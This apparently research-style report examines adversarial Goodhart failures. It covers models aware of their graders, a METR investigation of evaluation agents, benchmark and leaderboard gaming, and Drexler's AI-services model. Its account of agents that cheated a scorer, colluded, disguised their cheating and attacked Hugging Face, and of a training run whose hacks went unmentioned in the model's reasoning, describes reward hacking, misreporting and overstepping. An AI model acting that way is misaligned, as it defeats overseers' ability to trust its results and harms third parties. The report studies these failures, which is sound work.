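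Researchers can look inside a model for grader awareness that its reasoning doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was contributing to the score.

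Mentioning a grader is also different from acting because of one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates the two in an experiment where a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders. A second AI model reads the assistant's reasoning and records three things, any of which can be true without the others: whether the assistant mentions the claim, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test.

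Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that during training in February 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote comments to a reviewer even in tasks that had none. It also added many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it credit for them. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. Mythos Preview wrote the comments either because it wrongly predicted that a reviewer would read them or because writing them had earned reward in other tasks.

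Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents, Zvi writes that Argon recognizes evaluations much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one example he quotes, Argon reasons that it must not carry out a certain attack because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well, but its reason for doing so might not apply if it thought no one was watching.

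Højmark and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Schoen and others found that training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### Agents that went looking for their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents had to break into test programs and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents were trying to do. METR, which evaluates AI models,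 worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Within hours, the agents had learned how to produce the right strings without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. So they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answer keys.

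The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had never set up. An agent that knew nothing about scorers and just submitted its string would have passed. The agents clearly had a model of the evaluator, but its main error made them lose the exploit they already had. Withholding the scoring details didn't prevent them from forming that model, and it seems to have given them a reason to look for more information.

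There is much less evidence that the agents had a rival goal. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Most of what the agents did, including harming a company unrelated to the test, is consistent with wanting only to pass.

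Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. This is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that they cared about something besides their own score. But many of them had little to lose. The organizers looked for volunteers whose budgets were nearly used up, and some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One agent with a large budget left agreed after reasoning that its chance might be close to zero anyway. One researcher told METR that these agents had been trained to collaborate, so helping the others may have been a trained habit. The help was still meant to get agents a passing score.

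METR's conclusions about motives rely partly on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to these agents. The AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR warns that its account of the studied agents' reasoning may be too charitable. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, which would have been the natural way to try the tests described above.

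The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why. It says one possible explanation is that the agents learned they didn't need to hide their reasoning from scorers, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

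*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

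These percentages measure different things. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, from 100 to 126, then unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the penalty reduced the model's use of hacking vocabulary far more than the number of hacks it mentioned, and didn't reduce hacking overall.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to conceal anything.

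Selection alone could have produced the change. About one hack in nine was already silent at the start, so training had silent hacks to reinforce. The ratio of silent to open hacks rose from 0.13 to 0.57, a factor of about 4.5. Making silent hacks 1.5% more likely relative to open ones at each update would produce that increase in 100 updates. The model wouldn't need to know that anyone was reading or want to hide anything.

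Still, selection doesn't rule out intention, because a penalty could also favour a model that conceals its shortcuts on purpose. Such a model would need some control over what it writes while reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a forum thread on the Google result, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. That makes deliberate concealment more feasible, but doesn't show that it happened in this run.

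To test whether a trained model uses a model of its evaluator to hide its hacks, researchers could change only what it believes about its readers. If it mentioned its hacks again as soon as it believed that nobody penalized its reasoning, it would probably have been using an evaluator model to hide them. If it stayed silent whatever it believed, a trained habit would be the better explanation. Measuring the selection pressure directly would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during training.

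Neither result would establish that the model has a rival goal. A model that hides its shortcuts on purpose may be doing so only to avoid the penalty, in which case its only goal is still a high score.

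## Who else can play the adversary when the system has no goals?

People with conflicting goals can play the adversary even when the system has no goals. The people it scores may want a result that its user doesn't want to give them. Its developer may want it to rank higher than its usefulness justifies, and outsiders may feed it false information. In each case a person or company has the rival goal, so the failure can be adversarial Goodhart even on the reading that requires a rival goal.

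### Applicants who know the rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could therefore use the number of books at home to choose its students, but parents who heard about this could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

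1. Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their features.
2. Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees the rule and may change their features at a cost that both players know.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed features.

Jury wants the rule's decisions to match the applicants' original qualifications. Contestant wants applicants to be accepted, but with as little effort as possible. An applicant who already passes therefore changes nothing. One who would fail makes the easiest change that passes, as long as acceptance is worth the effort.

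Suppose a school scores families on an index, and a family is qualified if its original score is at least 60. A place is worth 20 to each family, and raising its score costs 2 per point, so no family will raise its score by 10 points or more. If the school sets the threshold at 60, every family that starts above 50 can get in.

| Original score | Qualified? | Cost of reaching 60 | Response to a threshold of 60 | Cost of reaching 70 | Response to a threshold of 70 |
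|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | 24 | Stays, fails | 44 | Stays, fails |
| 52 | No | 16 | Moves, passes | 36 | Stays, fails |
| 58 | No | 4 | Moves, passes | 24 | Stays, fails |
| 63 | Yes | 0 | Stays, passes | 14 | Moves, passes |
| 72 | Yes | 0 | Stays, passes | 0 | Stays, passes |

The school accepts two unqualified applicants with a threshold of 60, but classifies all five applicants correctly with a threshold of 70. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) similarly proves that, among linear rules, the best rule for applicants who respond strategically is the ordinary best rule with its threshold shifted.

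Under the higher threshold, the applicant with 63 points, who was qualified all along, has to spend 14 to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of cost a social burden and criticizes earlier work for looking only at accuracy. The correction also depends on knowing what applicants will pay. If a place were worth 40, families could afford almost 20 points, and the applicants with 52 and 58 would both reach 70.

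A rough estimate of these costs may be enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the message then loses its purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the cost estimates were inaccurate and spammers gamed it only a little.

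The school and the families have partly conflicting goals. Both are happy when a good student gets in, so Hardt and colleagues reject models where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They conflict over unqualified applicants, who know the metric because the school publishes it. Keeping the metric secret might not help for long, since it can leak and outsiders can often work it out from who gets in. The classifier is only a fixed rule that gives the same credit for unread books as for read ones.

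### Gaming or improvement?

In the game, whether an applicant should be accepted depends on her original features, so every change counts as gaming. If the applicant with 52 points gained the other eight by studying and became a good student, accepting her would still count as a mistake.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes changes that improve a person from changes that only raise the person's score. In its main example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company benefits. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score but not her skill. The company's past data may look the same in both cases, because skill and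 contributions are correlated in each.

Miller and colleagues measure improvement as

I(f) = average true quality after people respond to rule *f* − average true quality before.

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

The company needs to know both what causes skill and how hard each change is for applicants to make. Checking whether the rule uses features that cause quality isn't enough, because a rule that counts contributions can make applicants more skilled even if contributions only reflect skill. This can happen if learning to program well is an easier way to produce contributions than faking them.

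Miller and colleagues prove that any general procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out what causes what. The procedure they consider takes any data, along with how hard each variable is for people to change, and either designs such a rule or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose two variables are directly linked and people can change only the first. If the procedure finds a rule that improves the second, the first causes the second; otherwise, the second causes the first. Running the procedure once per link would reveal the direction of every link, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause. It doesn't rule out good incentives, since experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge.

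A rival goal doesn't always cause a failure. An applicant may care only about the salary, but if the easiest way to get it is to become a good engineer, the company gets what it wants too.

### Developers who train for the test

Evaluators compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, describes benchmarking as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything society needs, but knows only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then publishes the model's score.

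If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks, no fixed set can guarantee the best model for society. Even if the developer doesn't cheat by training on the answers, and its model really improves at the published tasks, society loses out on the skills that the developer neglects.

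Truong and colleagues recommend choosing tasks at random and keeping them private. Suppose mathematics, programming and translation matter equally, but the evaluator has no translation tasks. A developer who knows this will ignore translation. If the developer instead thinks all three are equally likely to come up, they will train for all three, and the model will learn to translate even though the evaluator never tests translation.

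If the evaluator draws a single task, society's loss is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where μ gives the importance of each task to society, π gives the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator will test, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. It is zero for the developer who expects all three subjects equally. A developer who expects them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% has a distance of 0.13, so the loss is at most 0.53B. For one who rules out translation, the distance is one-third and the limit is 1.33B. That limit is uninformative, because the loss can never exceed B. The guarantee therefore requires a developer whose expectations are fairly close to what society needs.

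Repeated testing gradually reveals the private tasks. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round, Truong and colleagues' limit on the loss after *t* rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, this fraction reaches 50% after 100 rounds if the evaluator draws four tasks per round, and 89% if it draws 32. Drawing fewer tasks reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier.

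The evaluator can counteract the leak by looking for gaps in its tests, for example through users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this using data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with an evaluator that initially tested only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, but rose and then fell when the evaluator made them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the selection, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. However, outsiders can't easily audit tasks that are kept private.

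The developer in this game wants only a high score, which would make it a pure metric maximizer. Real developers also want the customers and investment that a high rank brings, so they have a rival goal. They know the metric if the evaluator publishes it, and can otherwise learn about it from repeated tests. The AI model contributes the skills it learned in training, and it needn't want a high rank or know that the benchmark exists.

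How easily a developer can exploit a leaderboard also depends on how it combines results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter, and training on that dataset as a bribe that wins its vote. The study covered 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. If the leaderboard averages raw scores, a developer would have to train the typical model on 13 tasks to take first place. If it averages win rates, meaning the share of other models beaten on each task, the number rises to 22. These figures assume that training a model on a task is enough to make it come first on that task.

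### Picking the luckiest entry

A developer can also raise its score by entering many models and publishing only the best result. This is best-of-n sampling in which the developer selects among whole models instead of answers.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. To see what a developer could gain from luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

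LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If each score has a standard error of about 10 points, as the margins suggest, the best of 27 identical copies of a model will score about 20 points too high on average.

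The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. When the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

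Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough users have voted after the release. These new votes should correct a lucky score, but not the score of a model that its developer has trained to suit Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those wins.

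Luck would inflate top leaderboard scores even if every developer were honest, so an inflated score doesn't prove that anyone tried to exploit the leaderboard. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that came from luck. Seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 improved on the previous one by less than 0.9 points.

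Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. For Llama 4, it came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

Competition for rank doesn't necessarily make models interchangeable, either. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that developers improved most in the categories where they were behind but kept their particular strengths.

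### Outsiders who supply the evidence

Many AI systems answer questions using web pages that anyone can write. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes hearing that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell people. To test this, he posted an article on his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated his made-up claims as fact, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

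Germain wanted to expose a weakness, but companies use the same weakness to sell things. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI systems' answers. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* describes a growing industry that small and midsize businesses pay for favourable mentions by chatbots.

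In these cases the seller wants a sale, while the user wants good advice. The seller probably doesn't know exactly how the system chooses its sources, but only needs to know which sites it tends to use. The seller can then check the result by asking the system a question. This works because the system treats text on those sites as evidence and repeats it to people who never visited them.

Such attempts often fail. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who planted material on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most of the other planted topics had no effect. A likely reason the invented concept succeeded is that no other page contradicted it. Search companies also try to stop manipulation. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate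 the AI-generated answers in its search results (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026).

Outsiders can mislead a system without writing anything false. Manheim's forum list of multi-agent failures includes both posting fake reviews and discouraging the least satisfied customers from posting honest ones. For example, a booking assistant might recommend whichever hotel has the higher average rating. If Hotel A would otherwise have 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars and Hotel B has 40 averaging 4, Hotel A could overtake Hotel B by adding 21 fake five-star reviews or by persuading seven guests not to post their one-star reviews. The second method would raise its average to 4.03 with only honest reviews.

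The hotel wants bookings and knows that a higher average helps, while the traveller wants a good room. The assistant only compares two numbers. It has no goals and no information about what hotels want, but the hotel still has goals of its own.

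## What does the AI-services model say limited knowledge prevents?

According to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a system can't carry out plans that depend on information it has never had. For example, a service that knows nothing about people can't plan to deceive them. Drexler doesn't claim that ignorance keeps a service from exploiting errors in its metric. He also doesn't want every service to be ignorant, and he bases much of his case for safety on giving services bounded tasks.

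### Services instead of agents

Drexler, an engineer also known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of services. Each service performs a task for a client, and some services develop new ones. Many researchers at the time instead pictured advanced AI as a single agent that would pursue its goals across the whole world and rewrite itself to pursue them better.

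A service performs a task that ends. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence it applies. Acquiring more computers or protecting itself from being switched off would only waste resources it could have spent on the translation.

Developers usually can't read the internal workings of a trained network, so they can't directly check that a service is behaving for the right reasons. Drexler argues that they can still limit its knowledge and capabilities through how they optimize it or what information they give it.

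### How optimization removes knowledge

Stronger optimization is often seen as a source of danger. For bounded tasks, Drexler argues the opposite, provided that the developer charges the system for the resources it uses. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would cost something and add nothing to its translations. His argument has four steps:

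1. The task has limits in space, time and scope, so distant or later effects add nothing to the score.
2. The developer subtracts a cost for computing and for side effects that people would care about.
3. Knowledge and planning that don't help with the task therefore lower the score, and strong optimization removes them.
4. Perverse plans, which reach an objective by unexpected means and with surprising side effects, tend to need that knowledge and planning. Removing it reduces the "scope for formulating perverse plans".

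The third step is less secure than it looks because optimization removes whatever doesn't raise the score, which may differ from whatever doesn't help the user. For example, human raters scoring a translation service might tend to give higher marks to confident wording even when the translation is wrong.

| What the service learns | Added score | Charge for computing | Net gain | Net gain if the charge doubles |
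|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and vocabulary | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Route planning | 0 | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| Rare idioms | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| What raters like | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Optimization removes the route planning, as Drexler predicts, but keeps the knowledge of what raters like, because that knowledge raises the score by more than the penalty on computation lowers it. Drexler notes that the penalty needn't match the real price of computing, so a developer could double it to shape the system. Doubling it would remove the knowledge of the raters, but also the rare idioms, which the user wanted. The argument works best for knowledge that has no bearing on the score, and a system's model of its evaluator nearly always has some.

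The second step also relies on measurement, because a developer can only penalize side effects that somebody or something detects. Drexler suggests using models that predict what people would approve of, but these models are also proxies and have their own errors.

### Information a system never received

The other limit is that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be missing from its internal state and outputs. A capable system may infer some things that its inputs don't state, but not everything. Drexler's example is that nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

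Both parts of the condition matter, because hiding the scoring rules from a service while it works achieves little if its training data described them. The score is also an input to training, so a service trained on a million human ratings has received a lot of information about the raters, even if no document mentioned them. Drexler doesn't discuss this source of information when he sets out the principle.

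The limit also applies to groups of services, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. To make collusion less likely, Drexler suggests having some systems propose answers and others criticize them, giving each only the information its task requires, and running each from a fixed copy with no memory of earlier problems. A proposer has little chance of colluding with critics it can't identify and will never encounter again.

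Developers can also check for specific information by training another network to extract it. If that network fails, the information probably isn't there. This check would have worked on the system that hid aerial photographs inside street maps, since its second network was already recovering the photographs. Drexler limits the method to representations that aren't "adversarially opaque", so he doesn't offer it for catching a system that is hiding something on purpose.

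He takes the idea furthest in a proposal for dealing with AI systems that their developers don't trust. The developers would have these systems compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. Keeping the program compact would exclude geography, history, biology and almost all other knowledge about the world. A champion Go program, he points out, needn't encode the fact that it is playing a game, and a translation system needn't encode the fact that people asked for its translations.

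### Goodhart's law is missing

Goodhart's law doesn't appear in the table of contents of *Reframing Superintelligence* or in the sections that make these arguments. The nearest idea is "perverse instantiation", which means satisfying the wording of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Drexler mentions this mainly as a problem for planners with broad goals. He doesn't ask what happens when a service does exactly the task it was given, but the score for that task is wrong.

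We therefore have to work out for ourselves which metric failures his limits would prevent.

| Limit on the service | What it prevents or hinders | What it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| No information about people | A plan to flatter, bribe or deceive a rater | An answer that happens to please raters for the wrong reason |
| A charge for computing | Long searches for indirect ways to score | An exploit that is cheaper than doing the task |
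| No memory between tasks | Plans that continue from one task to the next | A habit that training has already fixed in the model |
| Different information for each component | Collusion between a service and its critics | A mistake that all the critics share |

The second column contains the failures that worried people most when Drexler was writing, and the limits seem useful against them. The third column contains failures that need no plan. Drexler comes close to these when he allows that a service might perform tasks nobody knows about, but he adds that such tasks won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Karl Sims's creatures met that condition by falling over, which took little effort and was exactly what their score rewarded, so Drexler's argument doesn't rule out this kind of blind exploitation.

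Drexler presents his control measures as a catalogue for developers to draw on as they gain experience, and says he isn't claiming that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

### Rewards are not goals

A service without knowledge of people could still be dangerous if it strongly pursued a high score and could learn. Reinforcement learning seems to produce such a system, but Drexler replies that this confuses the agent with the process that trains it. The training process runs the agent, records the results and uses the rewards to adjust it. Once trained, the agent can use its skills without receiving any reward.

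He supports this with a case from Google DeepMind, where researchers trained agents to play many Atari games. Scoring differs between games, so the researchers couldn't just add up the scores as if they measured a single kind of value. They had to keep rescaling the scores so that each game gave a useful training signal at each stage. Rescaling makes sense if rewards are information for the training process, but not if they are the agent's ultimate goal.

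Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a system's purpose and its goal. This distinction doesn't settle how often training on a reward produces a system that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader wanted, which is good evidence that training sometimes produces such a system.

Drexler agrees that reinforcement learning remains dangerous in the wrong setting. He imagines giving such a system internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring the price down. None of the limits he describes apply to this system, because it has a broad objective, a lot of information and the means to act on it.

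### A translator that knows about people

Drexler's favourite example, translation, is the strongest evidence that his case doesn't rest on the systems' ignorance. A good translator has to understand jokes, sport, chemistry and people's motives. Drexler expects translation systems to gain ever more of this knowledge, but still considers them safe because each remains a function that takes in a text and returns a text. He writes that bounding a system's task "does not require bounding world knowledge".

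In this case, the task's narrow scope protects the user. A translator that understands people well has much of what it needs to build an evaluator model, and it could probably predict what a rater would like. But if its goal covers only the current sentence, it has no reason to behave well now to gain influence later. In this report's terms, Drexler has moved from saying that the service lacks an evaluator model to saying that it lacks a rival goal.

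He leaves open how many other tasks are like translation. He thinks broad knowledge would be harmless in itself for tasks from driving a car to planning a city's transport, but warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous companies used it to seek unlimited profit.

Some of his safety measures even require services with a lot of knowledge about people. He wants models trained on news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict which actions people would approve of, so that other services can consult them before acting. Such a model could rule out many terrible plans. He accepts that it may miss consequences nobody predicted, and suggests inviting the public to find cases it gets wrong, which would reduce its errors but not remove them.

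### Advice that people want to hear

Advice is a harder case than translation because it works by changing what somebody does. Drexler distinguishes an adviser optimized for good results, which has a reason to make sure clients follow its advice, from one optimized to give advice that would lead to good results if followed. He says the second has no reason to manipulate anyone.

Suppose a business plan earns 10 on average but carries a risk of bankruptcy. If the adviser describes the risk honestly, half of its clients follow the plan, and the average gain over all clients is 5. If it understates the risk, 90% follow the plan and the average gain is 9. An adviser that optimizes for total results will therefore understate the risk, while one that optimizes for the result of following the plan gets 10 either way and so gains nothing by misleading people.

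However, this depends on how the evaluator measures the result. Suppose the plan earns 16 for clients in a strong position and 4 for clients in a weak one, with equal numbers of each. An evaluator that sees only the clients who followed the plan records an average of 10 if both groups follow it equally often. If the adviser words its advice so that only the strong clients go ahead, the recorded average rises to 16, and the adviser has again gained by influencing people's choices. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to estimate what the plan would have earned for the clients who turned it down.

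Drexler also warns that, under his own proposal, if developers compete and measure success by how many people want their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful. He compares this to news stories that spread because they attract attention, whether or not they are true. The chatbot XiaoIce was an early case. Its training objectives included keeping conversations going as long as possible, and it did this very well. This can happen even if no adviser understands its clients, because customers can select for appeal by choosing the version they like best.

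### Can the services stay narrow?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo questions whether useful services can be as limited as the model suggests. He thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He accepts that developers can train many services to care only about the task at hand, but his main doubt is about the service that oversees the others. To combine specialized services for new tasks, the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and excellent planning. It might also need to work on very long tasks in order to carry out complicated plans. An overseer with its own goals could use all the other services to pursue those goals, even if those services knew little beyond their own tasks.

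Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. Drexler's report illustrates how this could work with a system for engineering design. One part talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Only the first part needs much knowledge of people, and the third, which does the most searching, could have almost none.

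Engineers already divide their work roughly like this, which makes the example plausible. Other work is harder to divide. Ngo points out that to write his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He can't see how separate services would share that job. As he says, the real disagreement is then about whether divided systems can compete with undivided ones.

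Ngo and Drexler agree about another danger, which is that somebody chooses to remove the limits. Ngo thinks companies will gradually take people out of the process, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy has little left to do. Someone might then give the combined system an unlimited goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler considers this more relevant than the other threats people usually discuss.

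### Services built on general models

Developers now build many services on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted more than four years after Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), argues that his failure to discuss such models was a serious gap. It says the report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. The essay considers the omission understandable because Drexler was writing just before the language model GPT-2 came out, and it credits him with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one.

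This change weakens both arguments about limited knowledge. A service that processes invoices may run on a model whose training data also included text about auditors, graders and AI benchmarks. Charging for resources doesn't necessarily remove that knowledge. Training one broad model for a thousand tasks can be cheaper than training a thousand narrow ones, and some services need knowledge that others don't. Ngo similarly argued in 2019 that services that need the same abilities would be more efficient as a single system.

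Drexler concedes part of this in his own review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but he learned from language models that one general technology could provide many. He concludes that general abilities can support narrow roles, because developers can focus a model through further training and instructions. He calls the resulting focus on the task "flawed, but bounded".

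Drexler's only comment on limiting information is that current uses of language models are consistent with his picture, which seems too generous. Developers can still decide what a service sees while it works and whether it remembers anything afterwards, but they can't assume it knows nothing about people or evaluators. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew enough about scorers to worry about a check that didn't exist.

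Developers could partly restore the limits on a system's knowledge through distillation, in which a small model learns a single task from a large model's outputs. The small model has less room for general knowledge. The 2019 report lists distillation as a way to limit how much information a system contains, and the 2023 review cites work in which much smaller task-specific models outperformed large ones. But because the small model learns by copying, it may pick up any tendency the large model has to please its evaluator, even without the knowledge behind that tendency.

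Elsewhere, Drexler sounds less confident than he did in 2019. He writes that language models have no goals by default, but with the right prompt they can play the role of a system with goals, including one that plans to conquer the world. He also thinks that competition between AI systems may favour agent-like behaviour over time, and that this evolution can be fast. He still expects people who misuse AI to be the main threat.

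Drexler's more recent argument, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), is about motives. He traces our intuitions about intelligence to biological evolution, which produced every intelligence we had known, and holds that AI is different. If he is right, a service could know a great deal about its evaluators and still have no rival goal. But his claim is about how training shapes what systems want, so a developer can't establish it by controlling what they know.

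## What can a narrow service avoid if it has no model of its evaluator?

A narrow service with no model of its evaluator can't work out how to fool it, and can't deliberately behave well only when it is being tested. It can still exploit the evaluator's errors, because training and selection favour outputs that score well, including those the evaluator scores too highly. Other people can also still manipulate the metric.

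### The argument from ignorance

The case for relying on a service's ignorance has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A system can be the adversary in adversarial Goodhart only if it has information about how the evaluator scores its outputs.
2. A knowledge-poor service has no such information.
3. Therefore, a knowledge-poor service can't be the adversary.
4. Therefore, people who use only knowledge-poor services are safe from adversarial Goodhart.

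On the rival-goal reading, a service with no model of its evaluator can't itself be an adversary, because Garrabrant's adversary has its own goal and knows the proxy. A looser version of this reading requires only a rival goal, so lacking an evaluator model doesn't rule the service out. The maze agent that plans routes to red things, for example, has a rival goal but doesn't know how anyone scores it. Under the looser version, the developer also needs evidence that the service has no goal besides its score.

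The argument doesn't show that the user is safe, even if the service itself doesn't game its evaluator. A school's admission rule has no model of parents, but if it favors children with many books at home, parents can still game it by buying books that nobody reads.

On the exploitation reading, the argument fails because it relies on "information" changing meaning between the premises. If the word means a model of the evaluator, the first premise is false, since best-of-n sampling exploits the evaluator's errors without one. If it means anything the scores convey, the second premise is false once somebody uses the scores to train the service or choose its outputs.

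### What a score gives away

Suppose an evaluator picks one of *n* candidates. The choice conveys at most

log₂ n

bits of information about the evaluator, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For 1,000 candidates this is about 10 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store two letters.

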